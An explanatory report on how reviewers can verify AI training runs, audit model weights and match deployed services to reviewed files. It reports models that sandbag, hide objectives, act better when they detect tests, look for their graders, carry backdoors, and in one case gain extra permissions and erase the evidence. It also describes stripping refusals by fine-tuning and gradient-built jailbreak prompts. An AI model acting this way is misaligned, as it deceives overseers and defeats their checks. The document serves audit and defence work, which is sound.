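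Training runs also include human decisions, which the record has to cover. During PaLM's training, the error jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Unless the developer logs such interventions, an honest run will look like a false one. A deceptive developer could describe tampering as a repair, so reviewers should also ask for the error measurements that prompted each intervention.

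### Accounting for the computing power

An accurate record of one run doesn't show what else the developer did with its chips. Reviewers can estimate how much computing the declared run needed and compare this with how much the cluster did. For each token, a standard language model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to calculate the gradient. The total is therefore

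operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸. The run then takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Suppose the logs show that the cluster was busy for 60 days, which leaves about 25 days to explain. In that time, it could have trained the same model on more than 14 trillion extra tokens. But the explanation may be innocent: chips may have failed, engineers may have abandoned runs that went wrong, or the software may have been slower than expected. The declared run would have taken the full 60 days if each chip had averaged only 2.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

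Reviewers can check the training speed from when the developer saved each checkpoint. If the run processed about 0.58 trillion tokens a day, it took 35 days, and slow software doesn't explain the gap. The developer may have used the missing days for a model it never declared, so reviewers can then look for those days in the cluster's records and ask for the jobs and saved files from that time.

Many frontier models use only some of their weights for each token, in a design known as mixture-of-experts. A model with a trillion weights might use 50 billion per token, and the formula should include only those 50 billion. Using the full trillion would overstate the declared run's computing by a factor of 20 and could hide a lot of unexplained computing.

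The comparison relies on accurate logs, which a deceptive developer could alter. Shavit proposes that the chips keep their own record. Built-in software would save copies of part of the weights at random times and store a hash of each copy where the developer can't change it. Inspectors would then examine a random selection of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each hash. If the developer's record left out a run, it would fail this test if any inspected chip had saved weights from that run.

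Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. This assumes that the developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and that each saves its weights about once every ten days. A run 13 times as large would require examining only about 60 chips a year, because it would leave traces on more of them.

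This kind of logging would give reviewers much better evidence than the developer's own logs, but it needs secure chips and a reliable list of who owns them. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it was one to five years away. Until it exists, reviewers can compare the developer's logs with electricity records or a cloud provider's bills, which are harder to falsify if another company keeps them.

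### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula underestimates the computation needed for reinforcement learning because the model has to generate answers before training on them. Suppose the model with 100 billion weights generates 1 trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them. Generation takes about 2 × 10²³ operations and training takes 6 × 10²³, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the total operations.

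But models write one token at a time, which often uses chips inefficiently. If writing runs at a tenth of the training speed, it takes almost six days on the same cluster, while training takes less than two. The formula would predict only the training time. Developers also throw away some answers, run other models to grade them, and leave chips idle while the model uses tools. Reviewers need separate records of how many tokens the model wrote, how many it trained on, and how much compute the graders used.

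Training is also harder to repeat when it uses reinforcement learning. Proof-of-training-data requires the developer to commit to the data before training, but here the model generates its answers during training. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply in this case. The developer could still commit to the questions, reward definitions and graders before training, and to the answers and scores as they appear.

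For a chosen segment, reviewers could then rerun the graders to check the scores, repeat the weight updates using the saved answers, and check that the checkpoint in use at the time would plausibly have written those answers. Without the last check, a developer could slip in answers written by a person or another model. That check is likely to be approximate, because a model can write many different answers to the same question, and a careful deceiver could choose unusual but plausible ones.

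Synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model, takes computing that the formula leaves out. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that uses 400 billion weights per token takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as much as the whole training run in the example. The developer may have generated the text months earlier on another cluster, or used the same text to train several models. If it bought the text from another company, there would be no trace of the work on its own chips.

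The training record should therefore identify the model that wrote the text, the instructions it received and how the developer selected from its output. If the developer owns that model, reviewers can ask for its training record too, much as Jia and colleagues require a record for any model that training starts from. If the model belongs to a company outside the government's reach, reviewers may have to accept the text without that record and search it like any other training data.

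## Testing a model with its weights in hand

Reviewers who know where the weights came from still need to find out what the model will do. Casper and colleagues argue that querying it as any customer could is not enough for a rigorous audit, because queries can reveal faults but cannot rule them out.

Casper and colleagues give the example of auditors who suspect that a model panders to its users' politics. Without the weights, the auditors can only compare the answers it gives to conservatives and liberals. Access to the weights also lets them examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. If a classifier can't predict a user's political group from the activations, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This result is better evidence than a few hundred balanced answers, although a different classifier might succeed.

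### Removing the safeguards

The simplest test is to run the model without the developer's filters and hidden instructions. Trained refusals are harder to avoid because they are part of the weights. If the developer has a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow any instruction, the reviewers can use that. Otherwise they can fine-tune the refusals away. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

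Both options can make the model look less dangerous than it is. The helpful-only version has different weights, and a developer could supply a weak one. Fine-tuning can damage the model. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models to stop refusing, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell too. Reviewers should therefore give the original and altered models the same harmless questions. If the altered model is worse at ordinary chemistry, its low score on chemical weapons is little evidence that the original lacks that ability.

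Reviewers can also leave the refusals in place and use gradients to improve a prompt step by step until the model no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues note that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, which human testers would be unlikely to try. Some prompts researchers found this way on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

A faster method is to alter the model's internal numbers directly instead of the prompt. A model that still refuses provides stronger assurance, but if it complies, the reviewers may have put it into a state that no real prompt would produce. With either method, a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

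### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. To check for it, reviewers can score the model, fine-tune it on a few correct answers and score it again. A handful of examples contains too little information to teach a model a subject such as graduate-level chemistry, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

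The training costs almost nothing. Going over one 2,000-token example 20 times with a model of 100 billion weights takes about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × 40,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in one minute. Repeating the test after each pass takes longer. Someone also has to write the correct answer. For tests of weapons knowledge, few people could write one, and the answer itself would be dangerous.

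### A blind test of sandbagging detection

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tried this and other methods in a blind experiment called an auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones sandbagged and on which tests. The tests covered everyday reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe.

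Each sandbagging model did badly unless its input contained a secret trigger. With the trigger, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team, but was not allowed to train the models to defeat tools that read their internal numbers.

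The blue team had the raw weights throughout, but it didn't know how the red team had trained the models, and the rules forbade it from working out which original models these came from. It could compare them only with a small model it knew to be benign. In phase 1, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal numbers. In phase 2, it got another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct examples per test. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every benign model, with evidence that satisfied a referee.

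| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitated a smaller model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking only, with double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A benign model with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A benign model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
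| Yew | The small comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team lost both phases, with one model right in the first and two in the second. After phase 1, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It was also suspicious of Yew, which was the trusted comparison model in disguise. (The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team was probably less sure than these numbers suggest.)

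Permission to train the models made the biggest difference. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored Cedar's full performance. The blue team failed to catch Oak because it ran out of time to train the model on the hacking test. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The secret trigger raised it by only 13, so that result would have overstated how much of Oak's ability was hidden.

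Fine-tuning also produced false alarms. Baobab, a benign model, improved by 10 points on the science test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by copying the example. Training on one test did not reliably expose sandbagging on another. It did for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not for Oak.

Because of these false alarms, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove any sandbagging by fine-tuning on the test itself, whether or not they can detect it. This suits reviewers who want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, since they don't need to know why its first score was low, but it is less useful for finding out whether somebody is deceiving them.

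The game involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial round, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The planted sandbagging may also have been easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed on its own. Such a model might perform well whenever it detected training and return to sandbagging afterwards. Many open-ended tasks, such as research, also have no correct examples to train on.

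### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a model's activation for a token is a list of thousands of numbers, h. The simplest way to read it is with a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · h + b

Researchers choose w and b so that the score separates two sets of examples, such as statements the model made while playing an honest character and while playing a dishonest one. Probes take very little compute to run, but they may respond to some other difference between the two sets. In the sandbagging game, a deception probe correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But it also responded to double negatives in Baobab, and the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to act on its scores.

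Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, approximate h as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Someone then labels each pattern by looking at the texts where it appears. Building a dictionary for each model takes a lot of time, and the dictionary may leave out rare concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in English. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation, h, into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. For three Claude models, the descriptions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

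These descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and check them in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. On-site reviewers could follow up leads the same way if they had the training data.

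Describing activations in English takes a lot of computation. Each description can be almost 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript could require generating up to 50 million tokens with a model as large as the one under review. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) reduced the computation by averaging activations over longer stretches of text. This worked well for detecting when a model had invented a long passage, but it diluted signals that appeared at only one point. They also reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training. Their experiments used a model with only 8 billion weights.

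Critics question whether the descriptions explain anything, since a description could contain enough clues to reconstruct an activation without explaining what it means. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing cite another experiment in which several activation-reading tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

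Reviewers can test an interpretation by changing the activation, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that supposedly represents some concept, and α is the strength of the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a note that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they steered it from "reward" towards "penalty", it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect, so the model's answers probably depended on the reward.

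All these tools need some work for each new model. Black-box tests don't depend on a model's inner workings, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts as an advantage.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its creators first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. Its hidden objective was to please reward models, even at the user's expense.

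Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The fourth could only use the model through an API, and it failed.

This is striking evidence for deeper access, but it comes from four teams and one model. The game included no benign models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one. It also couldn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the same three teams had both.

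Later researchers separated them by giving different tools to AI agents, which, unlike people, can replay the game without remembering the answer. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but not with one trained on other text. The tool may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search for incriminating data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given English descriptions of the activations could sometimes identify the objective without access to the training data. However, the results depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them.

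Agents that could search only the early training data did better than those that could search all of it. The agents with full access concentrated on the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to start, and overlooked the invented documents. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

### Which tools work best

Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

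The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many pieces of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Activation-reading and steering tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered the investigator's success on models with stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

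These results seem to contradict Casper and colleagues, since the best tools only controlled what the model read. But ordinary chat services often don't allow what these tools did, such as having the model continue raw text or writing the start of its answer for it. Anyone with the weights can do both, so weights may be useful even for tests that ignore the model's internals. A more capable investigator than Haiku might also make better use of the activations, since Haiku sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

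On the hardest models, average success across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues think real misbehaviour could be even harder to find, because their training added one narrow behaviour at a time.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for the program that would grade them.

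Sometimes a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. Researchers can edit this reasoning to see whether it affects the model's behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't make these edits.

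A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of this at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and under 1% for real conversations.

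Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, none of the responses expressed that awareness in words.

The method can also find less awareness of being tested than the model expresses in writing, as it did on a blackmail test. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 61% chance of missing it completely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use their figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

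As expected, the measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is generally critical of the tool but accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

Reviewers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. They compare the model's activations on a prompt that mentions testing with those on a matched prompt that doesn't, then steer the model away from the difference. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour, so at least some of their good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But steering can also damage a model, so reviewers should repeat the test while steering in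 a random direction at the same strength to see how much of the change comes from damage.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get the same steering tools as a developer's own staff. Apollo would benefit from this because it carries out such evaluations itself, but without them, outsiders could be testing a model that behaves better for them than it did for the developer.

Developers now use activation descriptions routinely. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during Claude Opus 4.8's training, these descriptions revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented this removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

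### Comparing checkpoints

The training record gives on-site reviewers earlier versions of the same model, which the blue team in the sandbagging game lacked. By comparing two checkpoints, reviewers can see what the training in between changed. The easiest way is to give both checkpoints the same prompts and read the answers that differ most. This takes only twice as much computing as testing one model, but it finds only the differences those prompts bring out.

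Reviewers can also run the same text through both checkpoints and subtract one set of activations from the other. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent did this and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only use prompts.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for putting such differences into English. It was tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The method recovered the word for most of them, and it could reveal the purpose of fine-tuning before the model generated any tokens. It did not match the best existing methods on a harder test involving broad misbehaviour.

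Reviewers may not need a new tool for every checkpoint. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a single tool, unchanged, to several fine-tuned copies of a model and got a different answer for each, even though every copy was given the same text. Training a new tool for each copy would have cost more than the audit.

These successes mostly involved small, narrow changes. A long reinforcement-learning run changes many things at once, so a dangerous change could be hard to pick out. Subtracting one checkpoint from the other also removes any behaviour they share. A deceptive developer could therefore hide a behaviour by planting it before the earliest checkpoint it hands over, so the comparison is more reliable if the developer committed to its checkpoints during training.

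Apollo Research wants independent specialists to examine training runs for signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The specialists would report only their conclusion, to protect the developer's secrets. Developers know their own runs better, but an outside group could build expertise by examining several companies' models.

### Searching for backdoors

Reviewers can look for a backdoor by searching for a trigger, a short piece of text that pushes the model towards the same strange behaviour when added to many unrelated prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 32 years.

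Reviewers can use gradients to narrow the search for a trigger, but they have to guess what the backdoor does before they can tell whether they are getting closer. The trigger may also be a topic, a date or, as with Oak, a formatting detail, rather than a phrase.

A model may also contain backdoors that no practical search can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves two results about them. The first covers any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs. If digital signatures are as hard to forge as cryptographers believe, such an inspector cannot feasibly find an input that exposes the backdoor.

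The second result holds even if the inspector has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to certain classifiers in which the first layer uses fixed random numbers and only the rest is trained. The developer uses the agreed training method and data but secretly tampers with the random numbers. To distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Developers train every layer of a language model, so the proof doesn't directly apply to language models.

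This backdoor would also survive a repeat of the training, because the reviewers would use the same tampered random numbers and get matching weights. The scheme by Choi and colleagues defends against this by deriving the starting weights from the data and a random number. If the reviewers supply that number after the developer has committed to the data, the developer can't choose the starting weights. This would stop the backdoor in the proof but not one planted with poisoned documents.

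In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformers, the kind of network that most language models use. An inspector with the weights can't feasibly activate these backdoors without the trigger, but might notice their unusual structure. The same year, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that scrambling a network, including a language model, with a powerful form of cryptography can make a backdoor undetectable. Their proof relies on stronger assumptions, and the scrambling is far from practical for a frontier model. Ordinary training also wouldn't produce scrambled weights, so repeating the final segments of training should expose them.

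Reviewers may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 how to do this for some mathematical functions. Suppose a model is meant to compute a linear function f. Instead of giving it the input x, the reviewers choose a random r and calculate

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model receives only x + r and r. Both look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, and the answer is correct. Language lacks the structure that makes this possible. Software could rephrase each prompt before it reaches the model, which might break a trigger that depends on exact wording but not one that depends on the topic.

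Fine-tuning sometimes works too, as it did for Cedar. But Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that some backdoors survived standard safety training, and that training a model on examples of its bad behaviour could teach it to hide the backdoor better. Reviewers who don't know what a backdoor does can't easily tell whether they have removed it. Even if they have, users benefit only if the developer deploys the cleaned weights.

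### How far to trust a clean result

If the developer is honest, a clean result is good evidence. Nobody has trained the model to defeat the tests, so the main dangers are abilities and behaviours that the developer overlooked. If a model fails a set of hacking tasks with its filters off, its refusals removed and some fine-tuning on correct examples, reviewers can be fairly confident that it can't do them, unless the fine-tuning damaged it or the examples were poor.

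If the developer is careless, the same tests work, but reviewers need a wider range of them. The developer may not know which risks it has checked, or whether its training data contained the test questions. Reviewers should write new questions and not rely on the developer's list of concerns.

A deceptive developer may have trained its model to evade activation-reading tools, which the red team in the sandbagging game could not do. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and their audit never flags a model that has none. If the audit catches 86.6% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool did on one of the easier groups in AuditBench, a clean result reduces the chance to 1.5%. If it catches only 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, the chance is still 8%.

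Reviewers can improve these odds if they keep some of their tools secret and have enough time to fine-tune the model on every important test. Fine-tuning is harder for a developer to prepare for than a search for suspicious signs, because it can restore a hidden ability even when the model shows no sign of one. It can therefore support a claim that a model cannot do a particular task, even when the developer is dishonest, but no current test can support a claim that the model has no backdoor.

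## Matching the reviewed files to the software in service

Testing shows how the reviewed copy behaves, but users send requests to a running system that has more parts and changes more often. To apply their findings to that system, reviewers have to trace each part of it to something they examined.

### How the two drift apart

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a commercial model service into five layers: the supply of models, the engine that runs them, the interface that receives requests, the software that assembles each prompt, and whatever uses the output. A developer can change any of these after a review, often for ordinary reasons.

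| Change after the review | Why a developer might make it | Hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | To fix a fault or refuse fewer requests | Changes |
| Lower numerical precision | To halve the memory the model needs | Changes |
| A small add-on loaded beside the weights | To adapt the model for one customer | Stays the same |
| Different serving software | To answer faster | Stays the same |
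| New hidden instructions or filters | To respond to complaints or a new kind of misuse | Stays the same |
| Routing to another model | To save money on easy questions or at busy times | Stays the same, but some requests never reach this file |

Reviewers who compared only the hash of the weights would miss four of these six changes. They would also get a mismatch from a change in precision, which may be harmless.

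Zhou and colleagues call the property that customers want "service integrity". Apart from a condition about correct billing, it requires that for every request x

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) is the range of answers the service might give, with their probabilities, M\*(x) is the same for the model the customer contracted for, D measures the difference between the two, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In a review, M\* would be the system the reviewers examined. The definition needs a tolerance because even an honest change of precision alters the answers slightly.

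Zhou and colleagues surveyed 120 studies of such services, including 50 defences. Several use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from a dishonest provider, but customers can't adopt any of these without the provider's help. Reviewers therefore need the developer's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

### Why one hash is not enough

Suppose a developer converts a model with a trillion weights from 16 bits per weight to 8. The simplest way is to divide each weight w by a step size s and round to the nearest whole number:

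q = round(w ÷ s)

The serving software later multiplies the stored integer q by the scale factor s to get an approximate weight. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.7423 is stored as 74, which the software converts back to 0.74. The model's answers may hardly change, but the new file has a different hash. Swapping in another model would also change the hash, so reviewers can't tell from the hash alone whether the developer converted the model or replaced it.

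Reviewers can distinguish them by repeating the conversion. They run the developer's script on the reviewed file, hash the result and compare it with the hash of the file in service. This takes almost no computation compared with repeating any training. Reading the original 2-terabyte file takes most of the time, about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round each weight, so the developer also has to save that text and any random seeds. The rounding differences between chips that complicate repeated training may also affect those methods.

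A correct conversion can still produce a model that behaves differently from the original. In the example, every weight between 0.735 and 0.745 becomes 74, so many different 16-bit models have the same 8-bit version. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues trained a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, and then retrained it to behave well at full precision while keeping its weights within the same rounding intervals. The bad behaviour returned when they converted the model. Reviewers should therefore run their most important tests on the converted version as well.

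### A chain of commitments

A developer may convert a model several times before putting it in service. It might merge an add-on into the weights, lower the precision, and then split the file so that each chip loads only part of it. Each conversion should be a script that anyone with the files can rerun, and the developer should log it as

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, scriptᵢ, settingsᵢ, outputᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, c₀ is the hash of the reviewed weights, and cᵢ is the log entry for conversion number i. Every entry depends on the one before it, so changing an early conversion would change all later entries. The developer sends each entry to the reviewers as it makes the conversion, so it can't rewrite the log later. The reviewers can then rerun the conversions and find where any mismatch begins.

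The remaining parts of the running system need hashes too. The developer can put these hashes in a release list that covers the final weights, serving software, hidden instructions, filters, tools and routing rules. If some hidden instructions change with every request because they include the date or the user's saved preferences, the list should include the template and the program that fills it in. If the routing rules send some requests to a cheaper model, the list should also include that model, and the reviewers need to have examined it.

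In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone can then check whether the files have changed since the signing. But the signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved the files. A developer can sign a model that no reviewer has seen, so the reviewers should add their own signature after they have checked the chain.

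In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers a similar rule for a treaty between rival states. Each state would file hashes of all its checkpoints, and of the software around its models, with at least one independent body. The states could use only approved combinations of checkpoints and software, even for internal work.

### From source code to program

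Reviewers read the serving software as source code, but a compiler usually translates at least part of it into machine instructions before it runs. A developer could show reviewers harmless source code and run a program compiled from a version with one extra line. Reviewers can't detect this by comparing the source code's hash with the compiled program's, because the two are different files.

If the build is reproducible, reviewers can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the program in service, bit for bit. Many builds fail this test because of minor details. The compiler may record the date or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. These problems can be fixed, and volunteers for Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, have made more than 90% of the packages reproducible in tests.

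AI serving software can be harder to reproduce than other software. Some of it compiles parts of itself when it starts, times several versions on the chip and keeps the fastest, so two identical servers may run different instructions. A developer could avoid this by choosing the versions once and shipping them as fixed files, but would have to do this for each type of chip.

A reproducible build also relies on a compiler that nobody has tampered with. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two secret additions. Whenever it compiled the login program, it added a password that would let him in. Whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, it put both additions into the copy. He could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Nobody would find them by reading the source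 of either program, and a rebuild with the same compiler would match.

David A. Wheeler developed an answer called diverse double-compiling. If the developer uses a compiler C, supposedly compiled from its own source code s, the reviewers need a second, unrelated compiler, T.

1. They compile s with T. The result, X, contains different machine instructions from C but should do the same job.
2. They compile s again, this time with X, and get Y.
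3. They compare Y with C, bit for bit.

If C came from s, then X and C translate s in the same way, so Y is identical to C. Thompson's compiler would fail this test because C would contain the secret additions and Y would not. T only has to translate s correctly and not contain a matching trap. An old or obscure compiler probably doesn't contain one. Wheeler used the method successfully on GCC, a widely used compiler, in his 2009 dissertation.

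The method requires the compiler's source code, and Nvidia doesn't publish the source for some of the software that compiles programs for its accelerators. A government checking an American developer could reasonably trust Nvidia not to help the developer cheat, though a rival state probably couldn't.

### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried for years to match source code to shipped programs. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined equipment for British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but from 2014 an Oversight Board led by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre supervised it.

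*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that the first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to provide the full code and its build systems. The centre seems to have received the full code since 2017.

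The centre still couldn't reliably rebuild the products. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the computers Huawei used for builds contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of Huawei's build tools were out of date, and some produced different results from the same source code. By then the centre had a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions they couldn't use.

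The centre did better in 2019, matching eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board took this as evidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in use. But each match was still a special project for Britain, and the board doubted that Huawei would sustain the work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) also reports eight matched builds for 2020, and says Huawei promised to make matching possible for every official release of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since ended the board and moved oversight into a department.

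Getting from the first attempt to a set of matched products therefore took about eight years. British officials did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects they found, so the delay apparently resulted from poor engineering and not a plan to deceive. A careless AI developer could cause a similar delay. Progress came after Huawei had to supply all the code and do more of the matching work itself, with the centre checking the results. Reviewers of AI systems should ask for a repeatable build at the start, because a developer that can't produce one probably doesn't know exactly what it is running.

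The centre's 39 staff had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, which made their work harder. AI developers that adapt models for individual customers could create many more versions.

A perfect match shows only that the code reviewers examined, including any faults they found, is the code in service. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a match provides no assurance about the code's quality or security, and the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018.

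### Voting machines and slot machines

Inspectors can avoid having to match source code to a developer's compiled program by compiling the code themselves. In the US Election Assistance Commission's certification programme for voting systems, an accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code, compiles it on a freshly prepared computer, and hashes the result. The commission calls this a trusted build. Because the laboratory's build is the certified version, the laboratory doesn't have to reproduce the manufacturer's, and local election officials can check the software on their machines against the certified hashes.

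The machines also need physical protection. In May 2021, Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County in Colorado, let an unauthorised person attend the installation of a trusted build on the county's voting equipment. Passwords and copies of a hard drive later appeared online. Colorado's secretary of state barred the county from using the equipment because nobody could show that it was still secure.

Gambling regulators have to check machines that casinos own. GLI-11, a technical standard that many regulators use, requires slot machines to let an inspector verify the program with outside equipment or remove the storage and read it elsewhere. The outside check matters because a tampered machine could display the correct hash while running a different program. An AI server could do the same, so reviewers shouldn't rely on a hash calculated by software that the developer controls.

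Inspectors can cheat as well. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins, reportedly by altering the equipment inspectors used to check the machines. Someone outside the review team should check the tools it uses to review AI systems.

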